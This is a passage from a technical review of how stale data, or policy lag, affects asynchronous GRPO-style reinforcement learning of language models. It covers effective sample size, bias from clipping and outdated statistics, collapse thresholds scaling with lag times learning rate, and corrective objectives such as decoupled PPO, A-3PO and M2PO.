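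With a maximum lag of 8, the final recipe, ScaleRL, stayed stable for 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU-hours. The curve the team fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. But ScaleRL differs from plain GRPO in several ways, including capped importance weights instead of PPO's clip and higher numerical precision in the model's last layer, so the run doesn't show that training with other objectives would tolerate a lag of 8.

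The same lag of 8 eventually hurt performance in *Stale but Stable* (2026). Two runs used the same model, data, reward and optimizer, and differed only in their lag. With a lag of 1, the score on the evaluation benchmark stayed near 0.30. With a lag of 8, it climbed to about 0.34, then fell to about 0.14 by step 449. Stopping both runs at the peak would have made the longer lag look better.

Short sweeps can therefore miss collapse, the most serious risk. In the 400-step comparison by Li and colleagues, described earlier, a run that only looked slow at the end could have collapsed with more training.

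The table below compares these results with three others.

| Study | Lag | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *DORA* (32B model, mathematics) | Up to 1 or 3 versions, with 16 updates each | Moderately slower learning at 3 |
| Khatri and colleagues (8B model, mathematics) | Up to 4 or 8 steps | No difference |
| Li and colleagues (8B model, mathematics) | Limits of up to 8 versions | Slower learning at higher limits |
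| *Stale but Stable* | 1 or 8 | Stable at 1, collapse at 8 |
| Piché and colleagues (base model, reasoning) | 8, 16 or 32 updates per round of generation | 32 was the most that conventional training could handle |
| *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) | 1 to 9 within a rollout, or 1 to 30 between rollouts | Steadily lower reward, but no collapse |
| *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) (1.7B model) | New weights for the actors every 8 to 128 updates | Accuracy of 46.3–46.6% throughout |

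The last two studies used objectives designed for stale data, so their results don't apply to ordinary GRPO.

*Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* also shows that a run can tolerate lag in the sense of staying stable and still lose reward. The experiment varied the lag inside a rollout, which comes from in-flight weight updates, separately from the lag between rollouts. Training remained stable at every setting, including at a lag of 30, but the reward fell with each increase in either kind of lag. Lag inside a rollout did less harm than lag between rollouts, though the paper suggests this may be partly because its correction allows for uncertain tokens near a version switch.

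### Beam: five versions old on average

Lag is hard to avoid in agent training because some rollouts take hours. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes one of the largest such runs. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token. Its developers used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks of reinforcement learning, mostly on programming, mathematics and other tasks with tools.

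The median rollout took about 12 minutes, and about 2% took more than an hour. About one in five training steps included at least one rollout that had taken more than six hours. Beam's actors load new weights in flight after every update, and tokens were on average five versions behind the learner.

The system controls lag indirectly, by limiting the number of rollouts in progress and the number waiting in buffers, rather than by enforcing a maximum age. It also discards rollouts that miss a task-specific deadline. During the run, operators admitted more rollouts when the learner was waiting for data and fewer when the data was getting too old. In tests before the run, admitting more rollouts than the generation machines could handle slowed each one without producing more tokens overall.

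An average of five versions reveals little about the oldest tokens, since the opening of a six-hour rollout may be far staler.

Reflection AI also measured where the lag came from by splitting the age of the data into four parts: differences within a rollout, differences between rollouts in the same group, differences between groups for the same task, and the remaining delay before training. Differences between rollouts in the same group were the largest part. Fast rollouts have to wait for slow ones before the learner can use the group, and a shorter queue would not remove that delay.

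### How much of Beam's divergence came from lag?

Beam's report also describes how much the lag changed the model's behavior. The developers compared the probabilities the actors had used with those the learner assigned to the same tokens. The median KL divergence was $2.2 \times 10^{-4}$ nats per token (nats are the unit when KL divergence is computed with natural logarithms).

Part of this divergence has nothing to do with staleness. Immediately after a restart, the actors have the learner's current weights, so the lag is zero. The divergence was still $8.7 \times 10^{-5}$ nats because of the numerical mismatch between the generation and training software. Subtracting this baseline gives an estimate of the share due to lag:

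$$\frac{2.2 \times 10^{-4} - 0.87 \times 10^{-4}}{2.2 \times 10^{-4}} \approx 60\%$$

About 40% of the divergence would therefore remain if the data were perfectly fresh.

The subtraction is reasonable if the two causes are independent. For small differences, the KL divergence is roughly half the average squared difference in log-probability:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\log \pi - \log \mu)^2\right]$$

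The mean squares of independent differences add, so subtracting one from the total leaves the other. But the 60% is a rough estimate because the baseline could come from an unusual sample of rollouts. Short rollouts finish first after a restart, and the software mismatch may differ between short and long rollouts.

The actors' and learner's log-probabilities for a token differed by 0.0085 on average, so a typical token's probability differed by less than 1%, far below the 20% at which PPO usually clips. The differences seem to be concentrated in a small number of tokens. By the formula above, a divergence of $2.2 \times 10^{-4}$ corresponds to a root-mean-square difference of about 0.021, which is about 2.5 times the average, compared with 1.25 times for a normal distribution.

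At this rate, a rollout of 50,000 tokens has a total divergence of about 11 nats, so importance weights for whole rollouts would still be far too volatile to use.

Beam's developers put much of their effort into reducing the part of the mismatch that doesn't come from lag. When an actor generates a token, the system records which experts processed it, and the learner uses the same experts. The actors sample only from the most likely tokens that together account for 99% of the probability, and the learner rescales its probabilities over those same tokens. The actors and the learner also run the most sensitive parts of the model in higher precision. These measures leave lag as the larger source of divergence.

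Training stayed stable throughout, with a median gradient size of 0.0017, a 99th percentile of 0.0030, and no lasting drift. The score on DeepSWE, a test of programming agents, rose from 35% to 41% over the last 21% of the run. However, the developers introduced harder programming tasks during that period, and they changed the rubric for catching cheating at some point in the run. The report doesn't compare Beam with a run on fresher data, so it's unknown whether a lag of two versions would have produced a better model, or the same model with fewer updates.

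### Lag settings in other large runs

Other developers set stricter limits. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter programming model from JetBrains whose learner never trains on tokens more than two steps old. The actors recompute their caches after each weight update, and the learner ignores any token whose probability in the training software is less than half or more than five times its probability in the generation software. Kojic and colleagues added this filter mainly to deal with the numerical mismatch in mixture-of-experts models, not lag. They trained one version for 500 steps and a version with longer reasoning for 100 steps.

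*Motif 3*, whose one-step limit was mentioned earlier, describes a 314-billion-parameter model. Its developers trained six specialist models with GRPO, then combined their abilities and those of a seventh specialist in a single model.

Meituan built DORA and has used it as its default system for asynchronous training since 2025. *DORA* reports that the system makes training two to four times as fast with no loss of quality, including for LongCat-Flash-Thinking, a model with about 500 billion parameters. The system relies on PPO's clipping to handle stale data, and its operators must set the staleness limit by hand.

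Some developers control staleness without limiting the age of the data. Kimi k1.5 (2025) continues unfinished rollouts under new weights but, according to *DORA*, excludes the earlier segments from the loss, so the older tokens serve only as context for the newer ones. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash limits the number of unfinished rollouts. Khatri and colleagues list Qwen3 (2025) and MiniMax-M1 (2025) among the models whose developers made several updates on each batch, and Magistral (2025) among those that used in-flight updates.

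| System | Date | Lag | Correction or control | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam (501B) | November 2026 | Average of 5 versions, no fixed maximum | Same experts and token shortlist in generation and training | Stable gradients and rising benchmark scores |
| Mellum 2 (12B) | May 2026 | Maximum of 2 steps | PPO clipping, plus a filter on the probability ratio | Completed runs of 500 and 100 steps |
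| Motif 3 (314B) | 2026 | Maximum of 1 step | Version labels on every rollout | Six specialist models |
| Arctic-SWE | 2026 | Average of 2.0 updates, down from 3.1 | Better scheduling, recomputed caches | Nearly half the time per update |
| ScaleRL (8B) | October 2025 | Maximum of 8 steps | Capped importance weights | 7,400 stable steps |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking (about 500B) | 2025 | Limited window of versions | PPO clipping | No reported loss of quality |

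### Why a lag that worked is not a limit

A successful run shows that a model can learn at that lag with that recipe, but not what would have happened at twice the lag. Mellum 2's developers, for example, may have chosen two steps because that was enough to keep their GPUs busy, in which case the figure reflects the speed of their hardware more than their model's tolerance for lag. Companies also tend to report runs that worked, so a list of production settings will include few of the lags that caused training to collapse.

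Stale data can also slow a training run that succeeds. If it had made Beam's learning 10% slower, the model's benchmark scores would still have risen throughout the run. Only a second run with fresher data could reveal the difference, and few companies would use thousands of GPUs for weeks to measure it.

The lag figures in the table are also defined differently. Beam's is an average over tokens, while Mellum 2's is a maximum, and a pipeline with a maximum of 8 could easily have a lower average than Beam. In the DORA team's experiments, one version covers 16 weight updates, while Beam publishes a new version after every update.

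The comparison also depends on the learning rate. Mellum 2 and ScaleRL both used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales gradients so that a single update typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate. Mellum 2's peak learning rate was $10^{-6}$, so two updates could move a weight by about $2 \times 10^{-6}$. ScaleRL's was $5 \times 10^{-7}$, so eight updates could move it by about $4 \times 10^{-6}$. By this rough measure, ScaleRL allowed twice as much movement as Mellum 2, although it allowed four times as many updates.

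A lag of two updates in Mellum 2 covers more rollouts than a lag of eight in ScaleRL. Mellum 2 used 4,096 rollouts per update, so two updates cover 8,192 rollouts. ScaleRL's standard batch was 768 rollouts, so eight updates cover 6,144.

Two runs with similar lag can also differ for reasons that are harder to identify. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) describes two configurations for training programming agents asynchronously. Their measured lag was similar, but the average log-probability gap between actors and learner was about twice as large in one as in the other. Each method was run only once per configuration, so some of the difference could be chance.

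*FlashREINFORCE* (2026) distinguishes policy lag, the age of the behavior policy in updates, from policy drift, how far the learner's token probabilities have moved away from that policy. Drift is more useful for comparing pipelines because it already includes the effects of the learning rate, the batch size and the number of updates per version.

Effective sample size is another way to measure drift. Piché and colleagues tracked it alongside the maximum lag and found that their in-flight pipeline stayed about as close to on-policy as conventional training with 8 updates per round of generation. The maximum lag alone overstates how off-policy an in-flight pipeline is, because it describes only the oldest tokens in the longest rollouts.

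Measures of drift combine the effects of lag and numerical mismatch, so developers need to know the divergence at zero lag to separate the two. Beam's developers measured this baseline after a restart, when every actor had the current weights. Other teams could do the same whenever they restart a run, ideally with rollouts of typical length, and then check whether the divergence above the baseline grows during training.

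## Why can training on stale rollouts collapse?

Stale rollouts can make the learner's updates too noisy or biased, meaning wrong on average. The noise comes from importance weights, which can become so uneven that a few rollouts determine the whole update. The bias comes mostly from shortcuts developers use to control those weights. Either problem can lead to collapse, an abrupt and severe fall in reward. In one study, the risk of collapse depended on the lag multiplied by the learning rate, and lowering the learning rate sometimes only delayed the collapse.

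### Noise from uneven weights

The effective sample size (ESS), the share of a batch that still counts after reweighting, puts a number on this unevenness. For $N$ rollouts with weights $w_1, \dots, w_N$, Piché and colleagues define it as

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{(w_1 + \dots + w_N)^2}{N\,(w_1^2 + \dots + w_N^2)}$$

Equal weights give an ESS of 1. Suppose a batch has four rollouts with weights of 1, 1, 1 and 5. The weights sum to 8 and their squares sum to 28, so the ESS is 64 / (4 × 28) = 0.57. The update is about as noisy as one from 2.3 fresh rollouts, because the last rollout supplies five-eighths of the total weight. If that rollout reached the right answer by a lucky guess, the learner will mostly reinforce that guess.

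When the importance weights and the gradients are only weakly related, the variance of the update is inversely proportional to the effective sample size (ESS). A batch of 512 rollouts with an ESS of 0.1 is then about as noisy as a fresh batch of 51.

Noise often just slows training down, but with stale data, one noisy update can make the next one noisier. A bad update moves the policy further from the version that generated the waiting rollouts, which makes the rollouts' weights more uneven and the next update noisier still. In a run with a lag of 10 steps, Huang and colleagues capped each rollout's weight at 8, but the ESS still collapsed as KL divergence jumped and reward dropped sharply. This fits the feedback explanation but doesn't prove it, since a policy that was breaking down for some other reason would also produce uneven weights. Piché and colleagues used a cap of 5, and their conventional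 training with 64 updates per round of generation also diverged.

### Why long rollouts have more uneven weights

The exact weight of a rollout is the product of all its token ratios, so small differences add up over its length. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, and the tokens are independent. The logarithm of the whole rollout's weight is then also normal, with variance $v = Ts^2$ for a rollout of $T$ tokens. If its mean is $m$, the average weight is $e^{m + v/2}$ and the average squared weight is $e^{2m + 2v}$. In a large batch, this gives

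$$\text{ESS} \approx \frac{\left(e^{m+v/2}\right)^2}{e^{2m+2v}} = e^{-v} = e^{-Ts^2}$$

With $s = 0.01$, a typical token's probability has changed by only about 1% since generation:

| Rollout length | $Ts^2$ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 tokens | 1 | 0.37 |
| 50,000 tokens | 5 | 0.007 |

A policy change that hardly matters for short answers can therefore make the exact weights useless for long ones. *VESPO* (2026) also states that the variance of the weight grows exponentially with length. Doubling $s$ has the same effect as quadrupling the length of the rollouts. Beam's divergence figures imply a spread $s$ of about 0.021, which would give an ESS of about 0.01 at 10,000 tokens.

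These numbers depend on the assumptions. If the policy has learned a new behavior, such as checking each step, many token ratios in a rollout will move together and the ESS will be lower than the formula predicts. If the deviations tend to cancel, it will be higher. Real deviations also aren't normally distributed, because a few tokens change far more than the rest. *Stale but Stable* reports spikes in the measured mismatch when the lag was raised from 1 to 8, and attributes them to a wider spread of ratios rather than a shift in their average.

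The formula also assumes a large batch. The ESS of $N$ rollouts can't fall below $1/N$, so it is always at least about 0.016 for a batch of 64. A small batch may contain none of the rare rollouts with enormous weights, which makes the measured ESS too high.

GRPO avoids most of this noise by weighting each token only by its own ratio. With $s = 0.01$, the ESS of those token weights is 0.9999. But this weighting introduces bias.

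### Updates that are wrong on average

A larger batch averages out noise, but it doesn't remove bias. The usual ways of reducing the noise each add some.

The simplest way to reduce the noise from large weights is to truncate them. If the learner caps the weights of 1, 1, 1 and 5 at 2, the ESS rises from 0.57 to 0.89, but the last rollout's share of the total weight falls from 63% to 40%. The current policy is five times as likely as the old one to produce that rollout, so the truncated update gives it too little weight. A learner can also drop the weights entirely, which removes this source of noise but biases the update. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) derives this bias, which is zero for fresh data and grows with the mismatch between the two policies.

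Unlike truncation, PPO's clip removes a token's gradient entirely, and it does so for more tokens as the data gets older. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity Before Collapse*, trained models on rollouts at least 256 updates old. They examined 90 million training tokens and found that those with the largest ratio changes tended to be the ones where the model was most uncertain. Earlier work had found such tokens especially informative, so the clip was discarding useful data. Clipped GRPO learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy, but it didn't collapse.

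Token-level ratios add another bias because, as *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, they leave out how likely the current policy is to produce the text before each token. Suppose the current policy is 100 times less likely than the old policy to write the opening of a solution, but would continue it exactly as the old policy did. The later tokens then have ratios of 1 and get full weight, although their exact weight is 0.01.

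Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, found evidence that this missing factor can cause collapse. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 updates per round of generation. With the standard clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, training stayed stable but accuracy plateaued at a lower level. With a range of 0 to 5, the model learned quickly and then collapsed. Before the collapse, the average ratio for tokens in below-average answers fell sharply, which means training was making those answers less and less likely.

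They then tested which tokens caused the collapse. In each below-average answer, they identified tokens with ratios below a tiny threshold, such as 0.0001. Removing only these tokens from the update didn't prevent the collapse, but training became stable when they instead removed the other tokens that came after the first low-ratio token. These harmful tokens had unremarkable ratios but followed text that the current policy would almost never write, so a filter that checks each token separately will miss them.

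The advantages can be biased as well. GRPO divides rewards by the standard deviation of the group, which reflects how often the *old* policy solved the problem. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, calculate the effect for a simplified case with exact rollout weights and no clipping. Subtracting an outdated group average is harmless there, but dividing by an outdated standard deviation isn't. For large groups and right-or-wrong rewards, the update for a problem is proportional to

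$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{q_{\text{old}}(1-q_{\text{old}})}}$$

where $q_{\text{old}}$ is the old policy's success rate. If the old policy solved a hard problem 10% of the time and the current one solves it 20% of the time, the standard deviation should be 0.4, but the learner uses 0.3. The step is then a third too large, in the direction the policy was already moving. On an easy problem where success has risen from 80% to 90%, the step is a quarter too small. With groups of two or three rollouts, this effect disappears.

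### Trading noise against bias

He, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, combine noise and bias in one formula. For $N$ updates with learning rate $\eta$, they prove a bound of the form

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \mathbb{E}\|\nabla J_n\|^2 \le \frac{A}{\eta N} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_n\left(B\,\eta\,\mathbb{E}\|g_n\|^2 + C\,\mathbb{E}\|b_n\|^2\right)$$

The left side is the average squared gradient of the expected reward $J$, which is zero when no small change to the model's parameters would improve the reward. On the right, $g_n$ is the update direction, $b_n$ is its bias, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ don't depend on the learning rate or the number of updates. The middle term grows with noise because very uneven importance weights make $g_n$ large.

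The learning rate multiplies the noise term but not the bias term, so lowering it reduces the effect of noise directly but reduces bias only by letting the policy move less between generation and training. Clipping keeps $g_n$ small but increases $b_n$, and the lag then affects the bound through the bias. He and colleagues also show that the bias from clipping each rollout's weight separately can persist no matter how many rollouts a group contains.

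The bound limits how far training can end up from a stationary point, but it doesn't predict when a run will collapse, so researchers have had to measure that.

### A sweep over lag and learning rate

Song and colleagues trained two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 competition mathematics problems. They varied only the synchronization interval $S$ and the learning rate $\eta$, which stayed constant within each run. The actors received new weights every $S$ updates, so the lag climbed from 0 to $S - 1$ and then reset. Each update used 256 problems with eight rollouts per problem. They used plain GRPO with the usual clip and a small KL penalty, but no further correction for stale data.

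The table shows the update at which each run collapsed, with $S\eta$ in parentheses in units of $10^{-6}$. The two models gave identical results.

| Learning rate | $S = 8$ | $S = 16$ | $S = 32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 32 (8) | 32 (16) | 32 (32) |
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 64 (4) | 64 (8) | 64 (16) |
| $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | stable (1.6) | 160 (3.2) | 160 (6.4) |
| $10^{-7}$ | stable (0.8) | stable (1.6) | 320 (3.2) |

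Every run with a product $S\eta$ of at most $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ was stable, and every run at $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or above collapsed. Doubling the interval $S$ from 8 to 16 halved the highest stable learning rate in the grid. To narrow the gap between the stable and collapsed values of $S\eta$, Song and colleagues ran the 3B model at $S = 32$ with lower learning rates. At a learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-8}$ ($S\eta = 2.56 \times 10^{-6}$), it was still stable after about 1,400 updates.

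Among the runs that collapsed, the timing depended on the learning rate alone. Multiplying the collapse time by the learning rate gives the same number in every case:

$$t_{\text{collapse}} \times \eta = 3.2 \times 10^{-5}$$

This product is the cumulative learning rate, the sum of the learning rates of all updates so far. A run above the boundary collapses once this sum reaches a fixed limit. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the number of updates before collapse, but it prevents collapse only if it brings the run below the boundary. At $S = 32$, for example, cutting the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ delayed the collapse from update 32 to update 320. With the same limit, a further cut to $8 \times 10^{-8}$ would have delayed it to update 400, but that run never collapsed.

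The perfect agreement is partly a result of coarse measurement. The study dates each collapse by the first weights sent to the actors that show the drop in reward, so a collapse between two transfers is recorded at the later one. With $S = 32$ and $\eta = 10^{-6}$, the actual failure could have come at any point in the first 32 updates. If all the runs share one budget, their results together place it between $2.88 \times 10^{-5}$ and $3.20 \times 10^{-5}$, which is still a narrow range for learning rates that differ by a factor of ten.

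The team then trained Qwen3-8B on a different set of mathematics problems, with $S = 16$ throughout. At the three higher learning rates, training collapsed after 64, 128 and 320 updates, which gives a budget of $6.4 \times 10^{-5}$, twice that of the Llama models. At $10^{-7}$ it was stable for about 800 updates. The larger budget may not be due to the model, because the data changed too. The Qwen runs also used only one value of $S$, so they can't show whether the timing is independent of it.

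### Why would the product matter?

Song and colleagues offer an explanation that is part proof and part model of what might be happening. The proof concerns the bias, defined as the difference between the average update on stale data and the average update on fresh data at the same weights.

An AdamW update moves the weights by a distance of at most about $U\eta$, where $U$ is a constant. After $k$ updates, the learner is therefore at most $kU\eta$ away from the version that generated the data. If the average gradient changes smoothly with the behavior policy, the bias can be at most proportional to this distance:

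$$\|\text{bias}\| \le C\,U\,k\,\eta$$

The constant $C$ covers two effects of the distance. The old policy generates a different mix of rollouts, and the objective weights their tokens differently. Over a full cycle the lag averages $(S-1)/2$, so the average bias is at most $CU\eta(S-1)/2$, which is roughly proportional to $S\eta$. In the sweep, $S = 8$ with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-7}$ and $S = 16$ with $10^{-7}$ have nearly the same bound, and both were stable.

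The bound limits the size of the bias but not its direction. A bias that pulled the weights back toward the old policy would make training more stable. To get from the bound to a collapse at a fixed budget, the study adds four modelling assumptions:

- The bias pushes the weights further in the direction they have recently moved, as the outdated standard deviation does on hard problems. If this push is strong enough compared with the noise in the gradients, the movement sustains itself. The strength of the push depends on the average lag times the learning rate, which produces the boundary.
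- The direction survives each weight transfer, although the lag and the bias return to zero at that moment.
- The weights travel at a constant speed per unit of learning rate. This is plausible because AdamW rescales gradients, so a stronger push doesn't produce much larger steps.
- Training collapses when the weights reach a certain distance from their starting point, beyond which the GRPO objective is no longer a reliable guide.

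The collapse time is then like the time a walker takes to reach the edge of a field. A walker who moves in a straight line with steps of length $\eta$ needs a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$, regardless of how often new instructions arrive. A stable run is more like a walker who keeps changing direction and may stay in the field far longer.

The model accounts for both patterns in the data, but other mechanisms could too, and the study didn't measure any of the four assumptions directly. Song and colleagues suggest comparing stale and fresh gradients at the same weights to find the direction of the bias, and tracking how far the weights move. The explanation also fits one run poorly. With $S = 32$ and $\eta = 10^{-6}$, training collapsed before the actors had received any new weights, so a drift that persists from one transfer to the next can't have been the cause.

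The noise described earlier is less likely to explain these collapses, because GRPO doesn't multiply token ratios over a whole rollout. Huang and colleagues' run did use whole-rollout weights, so how a run fails probably depends on its objective as well as its data.

### Lag alone doesn't determine the risk

A limit on lag is hard to carry over from one pipeline to another because stability also depends on the learning rate. In the sweep with $S = 16$, the Llama models were stable at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$ but collapsed at $2 \times 10^{-7}$, although the lag was the same.

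The product of lag and learning rate, $S\eta$, doesn't have a universal limit either. *Probe the Harness* (Pan, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$. Uncorrected GRPO ended at 74–78% accuracy when the rollout model received new weights every 64 updates, and at 10–28% when it received them every 96. The stable 64-update setting has an $S\eta$ of $1.28 \times 10^{-4}$, at least 40 times the value at which the Llama models collapsed. Pan's tasks were easier and the answers much shorter, with a limit of 512 tokens instead of 4,096, but nobody has established which difference mattered. These results also come from runs of only 100 updates. A run that continued to 300 updates with an interval of 64 peaked at 82% and ended at 72%.

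The budget doesn't transfer to other recipes either. ScaleRL trained stably for 7,400 steps at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, which is more than 100 times the Llama budget, although its capped importance weights and other changes to GRPO may explain the difference. In Pan's experiment, truncating the weights at 2 was enough to prevent the collapse at an interval of 96, and accuracy ended at 76–79%.

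An implementation error can disable PPO's clip. Pan's uncorrected runs were supposed to have the clip, but the software computed the "old" probabilities with the learner's current weights instead of using the ones the actors had recorded. With one update per batch, every ratio was exactly 1, so the clip never acted. The logged clipping rate was zero while the divergence between actors and learner reached 7 to 9 nats per token. Developers can catch this error by checking whether the clipping rate stays at zero as the lag grows.

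The Llama constants come from a narrow setup. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and all the tasks were mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. Actors received weights on a fixed schedule with no extra queueing delay, so the lag followed a regular pattern instead of being concentrated in the longest rollouts. Most settings had a single run. The exception was the 3B model at $S = 32$, which had runs with three random seeds. At each of the four learning rates in the main grid, all three runs collapsed at the same recorded update.

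### A run can improve until it collapses

Some of the unstable 3B runs improved on both the training problems and the held-out test before they collapsed, so rising reward doesn't show that a setting is stable. Pan's runs with an interval of 96 reached 73–74% accuracy before falling below 30%.

Removing the clip is riskier, but it can improve accuracy at first. When Zheng, Zhao and Chen trained without the clip on data 256 updates old, accuracy rose well above that of clipped GRPO, and in some cases matched training on fresh data, before it collapsed. The early gains show that the old rollouts still contained useful information, so the later collapse came from how the objective used them.

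Warning signs of collapse may come late. Song and colleagues tracked the similarity between consecutive gradients, which a stabilization method called GAC uses as its signal. At high learning rates, the similarity stayed elevated through most of the collapsing runs. At learning rates near the boundary between stable training and collapse, it first fell to about 0.05, close to the level of a stable run, and rose again only shortly before the reward dropped.

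Developers can instead test a setting by running it past the point where they would expect it to collapse. Song and colleagues recommend a coarse sweep that includes several collapses, to estimate the boundary and the budget for a given model and setup. If a run at $2 \times 10^{-7}$ collapsed after 160 updates, a run at $10^{-7}$ would need to continue well beyond update 320 before its survival was evidence of stability.

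## Which changes to the training objective make stale rollouts usable?

Developers can train on much older rollouts if they cap the importance weights, center PPO's clip on a recent policy, or shrink and redirect risky updates. They can also choose an objective that doesn't depend on which policy generated the data. In the best results, models trained with lags of 128 or 256 updates did as well as models trained on-policy. But most of these results come from the papers that proposed the methods, and some methods did much worse in other researchers' tests.

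### Capping the importance weights

Truncated importance sampling weights each token by its importance ratio but caps the weight, as V-trace did for games. Pan multiplies the PPO loss for each token by

$$w_t = \min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)},\ 2\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the token's probability as recorded by the actor, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is its probability under the learner at the start of the update. If a token's probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.5, its weight is 2 instead of 5. The learner treats the weight as a constant, so it scales the token's gradient without adding a gradient of its own.

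Huang and colleagues tested several versions of this idea on a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning grade-school math, with a lag of up to 12 updates. They computed the ratio for single tokens, for whole rollouts, and as the geometric mean of a rollout's token ratios. They tried caps of 2 and 8, and also discarding data above the cap. None reliably prevented collapse. Capping the whole-rollout ratio at 8 delayed collapse the longest. Discarding whole rollouts left almost nothing to train on.

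Pan's token weights prevented collapse at an interval of 96 updates, but only in runs of 100 updates. Huang and colleagues planned runs of 400 updates and chose GPUs known for a large numerical mismatch, to make the test harder.

With much older data, capped weights aren't enough if the clip stays centered on the old policy. Zheng, Zhao and Chen added capped weights to ordinary GRPO at a lag of 256 updates and found that they didn't compensate for the staleness.

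### Centering the clip on a recent policy

Decoupled PPO, mentioned earlier, keeps the behavior policy for the importance ratio but limits movement relative to a more recent policy. Li, Wu and Shen (2026), in *A-3PO*, write its objective as

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\mu}\,\min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon\right)\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

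where every probability is for token $a_t$ given $s_t$. The proximal policy $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ is the learner's policy at the start of the training step. The first ratio corrects for the lag, and the clip limits only the movement since the step began.

Suppose an actor generated a token with probability 0.20. Updates made before the learner uses the rollout raise this probability to 0.30, and the first minibatches of the current step raise it to 0.33. The token belongs to a correct answer with an advantage of +1, and $\epsilon$ is 0.2.

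- **Standard PPO:** The ratio is 0.33 / 0.20 = 1.65. The gradient stops once the ratio passes 1.2, which means a probability of 0.24. The token had already passed that limit before the step began, so it contributes nothing.
- **Decoupled PPO:** The first ratio is 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5, and the ratio inside the clip is 0.33 / 0.30 = 1.1. The token therefore contributes with a total weight of 1.5 × 1.1 = 1.65, and its gradient stops only at a probability of 0.36.

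If the same token came from a wrong answer, standard PPO would keep lowering its probability until it reached 0.16, while decoupled PPO would stop at 0.24. The standard clip therefore blocks any further increase in the token's probability but lets it fall by half. Clipping around an old policy holds the learner back because it blocks movement away from that policy but permits movement back toward it.

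AReaL uses the decoupled objective, and Pan's truncated runs used the same structure with a cap on the first ratio. But decoupling alone doesn't make very old data safe. When Zheng, Zhao and Chen tried AReaL's objective on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at a lag of 256 updates, far beyond its intended range, training became unstable. This may be partly because the formula doesn't limit the first ratio.

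To compute $\pi_{\text{prox}}$, the learner has to run every rollout through the model once more. This took roughly 4 to 8 seconds per training step in tests by Li, Wu and Shen. Their method, A-3PO, replaces it with an estimate between the old and current policies:

$$\log \pi_{\text{prox}} = \frac{1}{d}\log \mu + \left(1 - \frac{1}{d}\right)\log \pi_\theta$$

where $d$ is the lag in training steps, for lags of at least 1. In the example, a lag of 4 gives an estimate of 0.29, close to the true value of 0.30. The ratio inside the clip becomes the fourth root of 1.65, or about 1.13.

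The estimate also loosens the clip as the lag grows. At a lag of one step, it equals the behavior policy, so A-3PO is the same as standard PPO. At a lag of $d$ steps, the gradient for a token with positive advantage stops only when the full ratio passes $1.2^d$, which is 2.1 at a lag of 4 and 4.3 at a lag of 8. This higher threshold alone would make clipping rarer, though Li, Wu and Shen interpret A-3PO's low number of clipped tokens as a sign of stable updates.

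A-3PO trained an 8-billion-parameter model in 14.5 hours, compared with 16.1 for exact decoupled PPO and 26.2 for synchronous training. The paper's headline speedup of 1.8 times is over synchronous training, and the speedup over the exact method is only 1.1 times. A-3PO and the exact method reached nearly the same final reward, 0.623 and 0.627, but synchronous training reached only 0.443. Training on fresh data shouldn't do that much worse, so the synchronous baseline's settings, such as a learning rate of $8.5 \times 10^{-6}$, may have lowered its reward. In a smaller test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, all three methods scored between 0.791 and 0.797.

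Other methods adapt the limit. *Stale but Stable* argues that PPO's clip controls stale updates only weakly because it checks the sampled tokens, not the change in the whole distribution. Its method, SAT, adapts the permitted change to the staleness of the data. *BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapts the clip because below-average answers can dominate the gradient on off-policy data.

### M2PO: removing a few extreme tokens

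Zheng, Zhao and Chen replace PPO's limit on each token with a limit on the whole batch. Their method, M2PO, measures the average squared log-ratio of the tokens:

$$\hat M_2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid s_i)}\right)^2$$

M2PO limits $\hat M_2$, the average squared log ratio between the new and old policies' token probabilities. If $\hat M_2$ is above 0.04, M2PO removes the token with the largest squared log ratio and repeats until it no longer is. Because the log ratios are squared, a token that has become twice as likely and one that has become half as likely both add to $\hat M_2$, whereas they cancel in a simple estimate of KL divergence. The limit applies only to tokens that PPO could clip, which are those with positive advantages and ratios above 1 or negative advantages and ratios below 1.

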